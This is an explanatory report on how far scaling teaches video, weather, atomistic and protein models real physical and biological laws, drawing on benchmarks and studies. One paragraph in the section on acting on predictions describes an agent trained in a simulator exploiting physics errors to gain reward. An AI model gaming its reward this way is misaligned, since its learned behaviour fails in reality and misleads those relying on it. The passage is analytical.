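A single large language model can handle many tasks, such as translating, summarising and writing code. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, argued that video models are starting to do the same for vision. "Zero-shot" means the model gets only an instruction, with no training on the task. The Google DeepMind group gave Veo 3 an image and a written request, then checked whether the resulting eight-second video solved the problem.

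Wiedemer and colleagues tested the model on 62 tasks, generating 12 videos for each. Some tasks were about perception, such as sharpening a blurred photograph. Others were about physics, such as what burns, what floats and how air resistance slows a fall. The hardest were puzzles, such as moving a circle through a maze. The researchers took a single success as a sign that the model had the ability, and a success rate near 100% as a sign that it was reliable.

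They also measured performance on seven tasks more carefully and compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier. Within ten tries, Veo 2 found a legal path through 14% of 5-by-5 mazes, compared with 78% for Veo 3. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 2 got the number right about as often as chance, while Veo 3 got it right up to 93% of the time within ten tries. Specialised programs were still better at older tasks such as finding edges, where Veo 3 scored 0.77 and the best dedicated model scored 0.90.

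The maze result allows ten tries, so it overstates how often a user would succeed on a single try. If every maze were equally hard, a 78% chance of success in ten tries would mean only about 14% on each try. Success also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. On one symmetry puzzle, the best and worst prompts gave success rates 64 percentage points apart.

The video model may not have done all the reasoning, either. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each request, and Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own could not reliably solve the mazes from the image, so Veo 3 must have contributed to those solutions.

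The improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 is large, but it could have come from scale, better data or better methods. None of the seven measured tasks tested physics. Wiedemer and colleagues left that to existing benchmarks, including one that three of the researchers had helped create, where video models did badly.

### A ball at an unfamiliar speed

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested directly whether scale teaches a video model the laws of motion. They made their training videos with a simulator of simple two-dimensional shapes, so they had as much data as they wanted and knew exactly what each model had seen.

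A video model might be trained on clips of a ball crossing the screen at steady speeds from 1 to 4 units a second, then given the first few frames of a new clip to continue. If the new ball is moving at 2.7, the model can do well by blending similar examples. If it is moving at 5, the model needs to have learned that a ball with nothing pushing it keeps its speed, whatever that speed is.

Kang and colleagues found that scaling gave essentially perfect results on familiar motion and steadily better results on new combinations of familiar elements. It did not solve motion outside the training range, where the models imitated the closest training example. A ball moving at a speed of 5, for instance, would tend to slow to a speed they had seen. Colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, speed and then shape. A model that had seen only red balls and blue squares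 would therefore be more likely to turn a blue ball into a square than to change its colour.

The study used cartoon-like scenes and models from 2024, so it can't show what a much larger model learns from real video. More varied training data also covers more situations. If the data includes balls at every speed that matters to a user, the user may never notice that the model hasn't learned the law of motion.

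*PhysWeep* (2026) has since applied the method to open video models trained on real video, testing for the same copying by asking for values inside and outside the usual range. The results can be hard to measure because the videos often become incoherent. In 110 attempts at a pendulum swinging outside the usual range, the model LTX-Video produced only one clip good enough to measure.

### How close are 2026 models to real experiments?

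Saman Motamed and colleagues introduced the benchmark Physics-IQ in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They filmed 66 experiments, such as falling dominoes and colliding balls, from three angles and ran each one twice. A model receives the start of the recording and must generate the next five seconds. The score depends on where, when and how strongly things move, and on how closely the pixels match. A perfect score means the generated video is as close to the recording as the second take. Motamed and colleagues found almost no relationship between how realistic a model's videos looked and how well they matched the real outcome.

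In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and found that 69 of its 198 descriptions were unclear. One wrongly described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, when only the brush rotated. They rewrote the descriptions and removed irrelevant movement from the recordings. With these corrections, six models scored between 25.3 and 34.8 out of 100.

The audit also shows that the score depends on more than physics. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October 2025 but 15.7 in April 2026 with the same descriptions, though the first figure comes from a single run. Clearer descriptions raised the April score to 26.5, largely because they reduced unwanted camera movement. When the camera moves, pixels change all over the image, so a video can score badly even if every object falls correctly. A model also loses points for an outcome that is physically possible but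 differs from the filmed one.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures relationships that must hold in any correct video, so it doesn't need a recording for comparison. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at its starting height should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed or the strength of gravity. A program can check this in pixels. Of the eight models tested on 40 such tasks, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored highest, with 57.8 out of 100. Artificial videos that obeyed the physical laws scored 97.5 for physics on the same program, so harsh marking doesn't explain the models' low scores.

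All eight models scored at least 93 on water in connected containers, but they averaged only 27 on free fall, in which an object should fall three times as far in the second interval as in the first. Fifteen per cent of the score is for coherence, and every free-fall video passed that check. Without those points, the models averaged about 14 to 17 out of 100 for the fall itself. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that video models pick up regularities, such as that objects fall, but that nothing in them enforces a physical law.

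When plain floating ice melts, the water level stays the same. If a stone is frozen inside, the level drops, because the stone sinks and displaces less water than it did when the ice held it up. Seedance scored 96 with plain ice and got no physics points with the stone. A model that had learned only to keep the water level steady would produce the same two results.

*Apple-π* (2026) found that video models generally did worse when the result of one physical law became the starting point for another, as when a sliding object falls off a table and then hits something. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws.

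### Changing one condition at a time

A model can produce a convincing fall without having learned what determines its speed. The clearest test is to change one condition, keep everything else the same, and see whether the motion responds. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way, varying gravity, friction and starting speed in 20 kinds of everyday scene.

Researchers estimated the gravity in each generated video by running the same scene in a physics simulator with many different gravity values and finding the one that best matched the motion. In one test, the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared. The video from MiniMax-H3, the model with the lowest gravity error, matched a gravity of 11.8, which is stronger than the Earth's. Across the ten models, the specified and measured gravity were almost unrelated, with correlations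 between −0.13 and +0.16. For videos with correct physics, the same procedure gave a correlation of +0.77.

Li and colleagues also used pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one, a sliding book tips a can onto a shelf only if the book is moving fast enough. A model that ignores speed and always leaves the can standing will get about half the scenes right but never both scenes in a pair. PhysRVG showed this pattern, getting 50% of individual outcomes near the tipping point right but none of the pairs. MiniMax-H3 got 67% to 70% of those outcomes right but only 19% to 23% of the pairs.

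| Model | Physics-IQ Verified, out of 100 | Last Exam in Physics, out of 100 | Both halves of a pair right, PhysResponse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | – | 57.8 | – |
| MiniMax-H3 | – | 54.9 | 19–23% |
| Cosmos3-Super | – | 42.5 | – |
| Wan 2.2, 14 billion parameters | 32.2 | 35.7 | 31–42% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 | 32.0 | 13–14% |
| Grok Imagine | 34.8 | – | – |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.1 | – | 12–15% |
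| Sora 2 | 26.5 | – | – |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | – | 18.8 | 0–5% |

MiniMax-H3 is well ahead of Wan 2.2 on the exam but well behind it on pairs, so a single score for "physical understanding" would be misleading. None of the three tests included Google's current models, which may do better.

Even these pair scores are inflated, because some of the prompts described the outcome. When Li and colleagues used prompts that left it out, no model got more than 12% of the pairs right. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a generated video of a falling apple. The apple may fall because the model has captured the dynamics or just because the text described the fall.

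The results offer limited evidence about scale. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 got far more pairs right than the 5-billion version, which got 0% to 8% right. But the larger model's error in gravity was still 89%, compared with 95% for the smaller one and 3.6% for correct videos. The two versions also differ in design, so size may not explain the improvement in pairs.

Targeted data made a bigger difference. Li and colleagues trained the smaller model further on simulated videos in which gravity, friction and speed varied. On kinds of scene left out of this training, its error in speed fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%, and its error in gravity from 140% to between 40% and 69%. Ordinary online video hardly ever shows the same event under different gravity, so training on it does little to teach a model what gravity changes. But the extra training did not reliably make the outcomes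 of events more accurate, and one version got fewer pairs right on detailed prompts than before.

Easier ways of judging videos can miss all this. Li and colleagues made a still video of each scene by repeating its first frame. On three standard measures of similarity to the correct video, the still videos scored better than every model's output. *PhysWeep* also found that an AI judge's plausibility ratings did not track whether the motion was physically coherent.

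### Predicting a description instead of pixels

Yann LeCun objects to predicting pixels because many of them are unpredictable and unimportant. If a car drives past a tree, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and a robot crossing the road doesn't need that information. A model that has to draw the leaves still uses much of its capacity on them. LeCun favours predicting compressed descriptions, which can leave such details out, and calls his design for this the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

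Meta built V-JEPA 2 on this idea. In training, an encoder turns a video into lists of numbers. The program hides parts of the video, and a second network uses the visible parts to predict the encoder's numbers for the hidden ones. The encoder could make these predictions perfect by giving every video the same numbers, but the numbers would then be useless. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by taking the numbers to be predicted from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which the training does not adjust directly.

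This first stage used more than a million hours of online video and no robot actions. Meta then added a predictor that also receives a robot's movements and trained it on only 62 hours of robot video, according to *V-JEPA 2* (2025). To move an object, the robot starts with a picture of the desired result, and its encoder turns that picture and the current camera view into numbers. The program tests many possible sequences of movements in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted numbers are closest to the goal's. The robot makes the first movement in that sequence, then repeats the process with a new camera view.

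Meta reported that the robot arms succeeded 65% to 80% of the time at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them somewhere else, in laboratories that had contributed no training data. Choosing a movement took about 16 seconds. With NVIDIA's Cosmos video model, which has to generate images of each possible future, it took about four minutes, and the arms succeeded less often.

This is better evidence of a usable model of cause and effect than an attractive video is, because the predictions had to be good enough for a real robot arm to pick up a cup. But the tasks were short, and for longer ones people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps. The tests also didn't vary gravity or friction, so V-JEPA 2 might fail outside its training range, as Kang's models did. A model that leaves out details may also miss something it needs to plan around, such as a thin wire.

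Transformer reports that LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build models that predict the results of actions more generally. He may be right that abstract prediction is more efficient, but the robot results don't show that it is necessary. General language models have since become able to control robots too, which is why OpenAI changed its robotics plans in 2026.

### Can anyone act on the predictions?

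A film-maker may be satisfied if a falling glass looks right, but a model used to control a robot has to predict which grip will keep the glass from falling. Suppose a robot could pick up a glass in ten ways. A world model that generates beautiful videos is useless here if it shows the wrong grips succeeding, and a blurry model that ranks the ten grips correctly would be far more useful. Researchers can test the model's predictions by having a real robot try all ten grips and comparing the results.

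The Free Press Journal describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a Gemini model divided a robot's task into steps and Genie 4 simulated them before the robot tried anything. If robots that rehearse in Genie succeed more often in reality, that will be much stronger evidence that it has learned how the physical world behaves than the realism of its worlds. For Waymo's driving simulator, which is built on Genie 3, the question is similarly whether a car that brakes later in the simulation stops where it would in reality.

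Mistakes matter more when an agent trains inside the simulation for a long time. An agent rewarded for success will find whatever works there, including ways to exploit errors in the physics. For example, if simulated boxes stop sliding too soon, the agent may learn to push them too hard, and the problem will appear only when it pushes a real box.

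## What do models trained on physical data gain from scale?

Models of the weather and of atoms become more accurate as they get larger, but recent improvements have come at least as much from new data and better methods. The models' main advantage is speed, since they can predict in seconds what conventional programs take hours to calculate. They don't necessarily learn the laws behind their data. In one experiment, a model predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity.

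### Predicting a state instead of solving equations

A conventional weather program divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell changes over a few minutes. It repeats this step until the forecast reaches next week. A learned model is trained to predict the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, without being given these equations. During training, it adjusts its parameters to reduce the error in its predictions. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own prediction as the new starting point.

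Google's WeatherNext 2 predicts 87 million numbers at each step of a forecast. It describes the atmosphere with 84 values, such as temperature and wind at 13 heights, at each of about a million points around the globe. A 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. Microsoft's Aurora cuts the map of each variable into patches and turns the patches into embeddings, much as an image model does with a photograph.

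The weather is partly unpredictable, and a model trained only to reduce its average error tends to produce a smooth compromise between possible futures. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe how WeatherNext 2 avoids this. In training, it makes two forecasts from the same starting point, and for each value the penalty is

average error of the two forecasts − ½ × the distance between them.

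If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a pair of forecasts of 18 and 22 gets a penalty of 0, while a pair of 18s gets a penalty of 2. The model therefore learns to vary its forecasts where the weather is uncertain. Forecasters can run it dozens of times and count how often a storm reaches a given city.

### Weather

Microsoft trained Aurora, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on more than a million hours of weather and climate data. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) reports that training took about two and a half weeks on 32 Nvidia A100 chips. Even at peak speed, the chips would have performed only 1.5 × 10²² FLOP in that time, about a fortieth of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022.

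Aurora had lower error than the high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the leading conventional system, on 92% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time. Its error was up to 24% lower for forecasts more than 12 hours ahead, though the conventional forecast was often better at the shortest lead times. For air pollution, where the conventional program also has to simulate chemical reactions, Aurora matched or beat it on 74% of targets and ran about 50,000 times faster, not counting training.

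Aurora's performance improved only modestly with size, by about 6% for every tenfold increase in parameters, so a model 100 times as large would be about 12% better. Adding more varied data also helped, especially with extreme values. Bodnar and colleagues saw no sign of performance levelling off.

Google's weather models have grown too. WeatherNext 2 combines four separately trained networks of about 180 million parameters each, whereas its predecessor, GenCast, had 57 million in total. Google reports a 10% to 20% improvement, but this also reflects the new training method and the use of four networks. WeatherNext 2 produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, eight times as fast as GenCast, which uses diffusion and so has to run its network many times for each step.

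The data also seem to limit how large such models can usefully be. When Alet and colleagues enlarged their model, it overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training data that don't help it predict new weather, so they had to reduce the weight of some variables in training. A year contains 1,460 six-hourly states, so four decades of records contain fewer than 60,000, and a developer can't collect more past weather the way it can collect more web pages.

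Google therefore turned to other kinds of data for WeatherNext 3, released in August 2026. Earlier models learned mostly from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. According to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), the new model also learns directly from weather stations and takes in live satellite images. It makes a new forecast every hour and predicts temperature on a 5-kilometre grid, down from 25 kilometres.

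Google reports that its rain forecasts improved by up to 60% measured against a NASA satellite record, but by up to 10% measured against rain gauges. The 60% figure is less impressive than it looks because Google trained the model on the same satellite record, and the gauges are the better guide to how well it forecasts rain on the ground.

WeatherNext 3 still needs conventional forecasting. Google's technical documentation lists ECMWF's analysis of the current weather among the model's inputs, and ECMWF produces that analysis with a physics model. If weather centres stopped running physics models, today's learned models would lose part of their starting point and much of their training data.

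### Atoms and materials

The usual way to simulate atoms is density functional theory (DFT), which estimates how electrons arrange themselves around a group of atoms and how much energy the arrangement has. Doubling the number of atoms makes a DFT calculation take about eight times as long, but only doubles the work for a learned model.

In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's UMA models on density functional theory (DFT) results for 459 million arrangements of atoms. Each model receives every atom's element and position and predicts the total energy. The forces follow from how that energy changes as atoms move. If moving an atom 0.01 ångström to the right raises the energy by 5 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt), a force of 500 meV per ångström pushes it back to the left. A simulation program moves every atom slightly in response to these forces, then recalculates the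 forces.

The small UMA model simulates 1,000 atoms at 16 steps a second on one chip, so a million steps take about 17 hours. If each DFT calculation took an hour, the same simulation would take more than a century. But a million steps cover only about a nanosecond, and many chemical processes take far longer, so speed matters nearly as much as accuracy.

Meta used a mixture of experts to make the models larger without slowing them down. The mix of experts depends only on which elements are present and on other properties that stay fixed during a simulation, so a program can combine the experts into one smaller network before the first step. The small model has 150 million parameters but runs as fast as one with 6 million.

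To find the best model size, Wood and colleagues followed a method from the Chinchilla study, training models of different sizes with the same compute. Between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, the best model size and amount of data grew with compute according to a power law. They extended this trend to their budget of about 10²² FLOP and estimated that an ordinary network should have 700 million parameters.

At larger sizes the benefits were less clear. A mixture of experts could match an ordinary network that had about 2.5 times as many active parameters, but this advantage nearly disappeared at 700 million parameters. Wood and colleagues suspect they had run out of data. Training on the data more than two or three times caused overfitting, and the largest model did worse on unfamiliar alloys. On a popular test of predicting whether new materials are stable, models of every size did well enough that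 the researchers doubted a larger one would do better.

A small model that Meta added in March 2026 shows how much accuracy can improve without running a larger network. The table gives average errors in meV and the accuracy that Wood and colleagues consider useful in practice.

| Test | Small 1.1 (6 million active parameters) | Small 1.2 (6 million) | Medium 1.1 (50 million) | Useful accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
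| Inorganic crystals, per atom | 20.2 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 10–20 |
| Unfamiliar alloys, per atom | 24.9 | 17.2 | 21.9 | 10–20 |
| Molecules of unfamiliar composition | 73.6 | 44.2 | 59.9 | 43 |
| Molecules on unfamiliar catalysts | 68.8 | 64.5 | 45.5 | 100 |
| Molecular crystals, per atom | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1–3 |
| Gases in unfamiliar porous materials | 289.9 | 302.5 | 294.1 | 100 |

The new small model beats the medium one on the first three tests with about an eighth of the active parameters, but the medium model is clearly better on catalysts. Meta gave the new small model more data, more experts and more precise arithmetic in training. On the porous materials, which matter for capturing carbon dioxide, size made almost no difference, and none of the three models is close to useful accuracy.

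Some errors come from the models' design. The small and medium models pass information only between atoms less than 6 ångströms apart, so in their predictions a surface has no effect on a molecule 7 ångströms away. DFT is also an approximation, so a model that reproduced its results perfectly would reproduce its errors too.

### Does learning many systems help with a new one?

Fluids are well suited to this because similar equations describe water, air and the gas in an exploding star. In 2024, the research collaboration Polymathic AI released The Well, which contains 15 terabytes of simulations from 16 datasets. Its 2025 model Walrus has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 19 kinds of system, including plasmas, sound waves and ordinary fluids. Polymathic reports that Walrus outperformed earlier general models, including on systems it was adapted to after pretraining. Those earlier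 models were also trained on several systems, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of variety.

Aurora provides a more direct test, because Microsoft compared the pretrained model with the same design trained from scratch. Pretraining improved its air pollution forecasts by 54% on average and its high-resolution weather forecasts by 25%. Both tasks had only a few years of good data, which is when pretraining should help most. They are also close to what Aurora learned in pretraining, since wind carries pollution. *Xaurora* (2026), by other researchers, starts from Aurora's parameters and adapts the model, with few changes to the design, to produce a range of possible forecasts.

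Whether UMA benefited from training on varied data depended on the model's size. A small model without experts did worse when trained on every kind of chemistry than when it specialised in one. Adding experts removed most of that penalty. The largest model generally did better with all the data, even without experts, partly because it overfitted less. In models trained on both images and text, the two kinds of data similarly go from competing to helping each other as the models grow.

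### A model that predicted orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a model trained to predict orbits would make the same advance.

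They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly. To find out what it had learned, they used a method they call an inductive bias probe:

1. They made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples. In each dataset, the quantity to predict was a different simple function of the planets' true state, meaning their masses, relative positions and velocities.
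2. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
3. They had every copy make predictions for the same new orbits.
4. They checked whether orbits in similar states got similar predictions, and compared the results with those of a simple model that received the true state directly.

A hundred examples can't determine the answer for every other orbit, so the model's other predictions depend on what it has already learned. If it had learned to represent orbits by masses, positions and velocities, it would make similar predictions for similar states. But it often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

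They also trained the model to predict the force of gravity, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was correct. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

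Vafa and colleagues gave the model two correct force values from each test orbit, after which only the distance changes. This keeps the test fair even though a planet's path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

Pretraining can still help a lot with a related task when a model has not fully learned the underlying rules. In an experiment with the board game Othello, a transformer trained to predict moves had a poor grasp of the board by the same kind of probe. After further training, though, it could tell which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that had not learned the game first.

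### Was the training set-up to blame?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Neighbouring bins began with unrelated embeddings, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't work out gravity. More data helped, with diminishing returns, but using fewer bins helped much more.

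Liu and colleagues then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. When the model could use 100 earlier positions in the orbit, its internal values encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. When it could use only two, they encoded the force almost perfectly.

Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt,

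next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the acceleration. A model given only two positions can't fit an ellipse reliably, so it has to calculate something like the force.

This is good evidence that transformers can represent gravity and that more data is an inefficient way to overcome a bad choice of tokens. It doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, who tested whether a model uses a law when it learns a new task. Liu and colleagues met a weaker requirement by showing that the force could be read from the network. Their planets also all orbited the same sun, so the model never had to work out the effect of different masses.

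Their Keplerian version, which used 100 positions, made better long-range predictions than the version that used two. A developer who chose models by prediction error alone would have picked the Keplerian version, so even steady progress in prediction may not lead a model to the underlying law. The video models that predicted familiar motion well but failed at new speeds had much the same problem.

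### What general language models can do themselves

Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data all covered Newton's law. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models evidently did not connect the numbers with Newton's law, even though they could have stated it.

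Those models are now more than a year old, and in the test they had to write their predictions as text. The task is much easier for an agent that can run code. The sun was at the origin, so a short program could calculate 1/r² for every position and use one known force to find the missing constant. Setting up a simulation takes much the same skills as the experiments Claude agents ran in Anthropic's study of alignment faults. The harder part is recognising when a simulation has the wrong settings but still produces believable numbers.

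For a single calculation, such an agent can often use a conventional solver instead of a learned physics model. Learned models are worth using when a task takes millions of steps or many repeated forecasts. A language model can't practically replace them by writing out the answers. At three tokens per number, a single 15-day forecast in WeatherNext 2's format would take about 16 billion tokens, while WeatherNext 2 produces one in less than a minute on one chip.

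Specialist models are therefore likely to remain useful as tools for general models. Meta has released UMA's parameters and Microsoft has released several versions of Aurora, so an agent can already run them. Better agents could also improve the specialists, for example by choosing which DFT calculations to add to the training data, perhaps starting with porous materials, where UMA makes large errors.

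## What do models trained on biological data gain from scale?

Scale helps biological models less reliably than it helps language models. Larger protein models predict sequences better and can design a wider range of working proteins, but beyond about a billion parameters, their predictions of whether a mutation is harmful often stop improving or get worse. Until recently, large models of how cells respond to drugs and gene changes often predicted no better than a simple average. Biologists can also benefit from scale through general language models, which can read papers, plan experiments and run the specialist models as tools.

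### What the models predict

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids or the next one in the chain. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, does this for a protein's sequence, structure and function together, so a user can specify some parts and let the model fill in the rest. The company used it to design a protein that glowed in the laboratory and shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein.

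Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence and can process a million letters at once. Researchers used versions of Evo 2 and its predecessor to design genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome also reads up to a million letters, but it learns to predict laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene is in a certain kind of cell. To study a mutation, a researcher runs the model on both the original and the altered DNA and compares the predictions. It matched or beat the best earlier models on 24 of 26 tests of this kind.

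AlphaFold 3 predicts the 3D structure of several molecules joined together, such as a protein and a drug. It starts with the atoms in random positions and refines them by diffusion, as an image generator refines noise into a picture. On a standard test, it placed 76% of drug-like molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, compared with 52% for a conventional program.

Google's cell models, C2S-Scale and CellGemma, read a "cell sentence", a list of a cell's genes in order of activity. CellGemma predicts which genes will become more or less active after a drug treatment or a change to a gene.

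These models were trained with much less compute than the leading language models. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 imply that its training took about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if its chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed. The last column compares each model with that figure.

| Model | Training data | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Fraction of GPT-4.5's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 2025 | 9.3 trillion DNA letters | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1/90 |
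| ESM3, 2024 | 2.8 billion proteins | 98 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1/190 |
| ProGen3, 2025 | 1.5 trillion amino acids | 46 billion, partly active | under 4.1 × 10²³ | under 1/480 |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Measured and predicted structures | under 1 billion | about 4 × 10²² | 1/5,000 |
| CellGemma, 2026 | 564 million cell profiles | 8 billion, 4.5 billion effective | 1.4 × 10²² | 1/15,000 |
| C2S-Scale, 2025 | Over 1 billion tokens of cell data and text | 27 billion | – | – |
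| AlphaGenome, 2025 | Laboratory measurements on human and mouse DNA | about 450 million | – | – |

The CellGemma figure comes from applying the six-operation rule to the 500 billion tokens reported in MeteoWeb's *CellGemma di Google DeepMind* (2026). It excludes the compute Google used to train the underlying Gemma 4 model. Google has not published AlphaGenome's total training compute, but training one copy took only four hours.

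Evo 2 used the most compute of the models in the table, but it ranks near the bottom of ProteinGym, the main benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations, according to a survey of protein models by the blogger arogozhnikov (2026). This suggests that spending more may not be enough to improve these models.

### Why a better predictor can judge mutations worse

ProteinGym draws on experiments in which researchers made many mutated versions of a protein and measured how well each one worked, a quality that biologists call fitness. A language model has never seen these measurements. Researchers get a prediction from it by hiding one amino acid and comparing the probabilities the model gives to the mutated and original versions:

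score = ln p(mutated) − ln p(original)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 30% and two possible replacements 10% and 0.1%, the replacements score −1.1 and −5.7. The second mutation should do more damage, because evolution removes proteins that don't work, so an amino acid that rarely appears in a certain context is probably harmful there.

Larger protein language models are better at predicting protein fitness, but only up to a point. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several families of models on this task. In the ESM2 family, the model with 650 million parameters does better than those with 3 billion and 15 billion. The xTrimoPGLM model with 3 billion parameters beats the versions with 10 billion and 100 billion, and the ProGen3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion beat those with 10 billion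 and 46 billion. In all three families, the larger models are still better at the task they trained on, predicting natural sequences.

Hou and colleagues trace the problem to overconfidence. A model's probabilities for the 20 amino acids must add up to 100%. A model that has learned nothing gives each one 5%, so every mutation scores zero. A model that gives the original amino acid 99.9% leaves 0.1% for the other 19, and if it splits this equally, every mutation scores about −9.9. Neither model's scores distinguish harmful mutations from harmless ones.

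For PTEN, a protein that suppresses tumours, a mid-sized ESM2 model predicted the effects of mutations better than the smallest or largest one. In experiments, about a fifth of PTEN mutations were harmful. The smallest model scored nearly all mutations close to zero, and the largest scored most as very harmful. Both models' scores had correlations below 0.3 with the measurements, while the 150-million-parameter model reached 0.55 for cell growth and 0.46 for stability.

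Across 154 experiments, ESM2 did best on proteins whose amino acids it predicted with a typical probability of about 30%, a log-perplexity of 1.2. Near that level, models of every size did about equally well. Larger models do worse on average because they predict more proteins with probabilities above that level. *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference* (Gordon, Lu and Abbeel, 2025) had also linked poor predictions to sequences to which a model assigns a very high or very low likelihood.

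A model's confidence in a protein also depends on things unrelated to fitness. Hou and colleagues compared five models that had the same design and training data and differed only in the random choices made during training. One gave the protein Mafg a typical probability of 33% per amino acid, and another gave it 10%.

Lower loss on text has usually come with greater ability, but here a useful ability declines as loss improves. arogozhnikov argues that language models benefited from text in which people had already discussed almost every problem, with examples. A database of protein sequences has no such discussion and only lists proteins that evolution kept, without recording how stable they are or how tightly they bind to a drug.

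### Biased databases

The sequences that biologists have collected are also unrepresentative of life as a whole, because researchers have sequenced humans, mice and the bacterium *E. coli* far more thoroughly than most other organisms. Valence Labs' *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* summarises a study in which the species a protein came from explained 26% to 69% of the variation in the probability a model assigned to it, depending on the model, after accounting for the type of protein. If a protein comes from a microbe that lives in hot springs, such a model may assign higher probabilities to changes that make it more like the *E. coli* version, even if those changes stop the protein from working in the heat.

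Related species also share many amino acids only because they inherited them from a common ancestor. A larger model can memorise more of these inherited similarities, which lowers its loss but doesn't help it predict fitness.

The best evidence that bias causes much of the plateau is that correcting for it helps. *From Likelihood to Fitness* averages a model's scores for a mutation over related sequences that face similar evolutionary pressures, so that the peculiarities of any one sequence matter less. This improved predictions for models of all sizes without retraining and reversed the plateau, making the largest protein models the most accurate. The large models had evidently learned something useful that the usual score did not reflect.

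Other researchers get better results by giving the model more relevant information. The leading methods on ProteinGym combine a protein's structure with an alignment of related proteins, which directly shows the positions evolution has left unchanged. ProSST, which also ranks near the top, uses structure without an alignment and does best at around 110 million parameters. arogozhnikov reports that its larger versions predict amino acids better but the effects of mutations worse, so adding structure doesn't automatically remove this problem.

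*Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* trained models on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Performance rose overall as sequences were added and did not level off, but some years' additions made it worse. In an experiment on one protein family, a set of laboratory measurements improved performance as much as a decade of newly collected sequences. A company interested in one kind of protein may therefore find its own experiments a better investment than a larger model.

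### What larger protein models do better

In *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, Bhatnagar et al. (2025) made proteins designed by ProGen3 models of different sizes and tested them in the laboratory. The larger models produced viable proteins from a much wider range of families. They also gained more from further training on laboratory data. Before this training, the largest models were worse at predicting the effects of mutations than some smaller ones, but afterwards larger models tended to do better.

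Language models followed a similar pattern, with better base models gaining more from reinforcement learning. The result also fits Hou and colleagues' explanation. When a model is trained directly on measured fitness, its fitness predictions no longer depend on the probability of a sequence, so overconfidence about the original amino acid does less harm.

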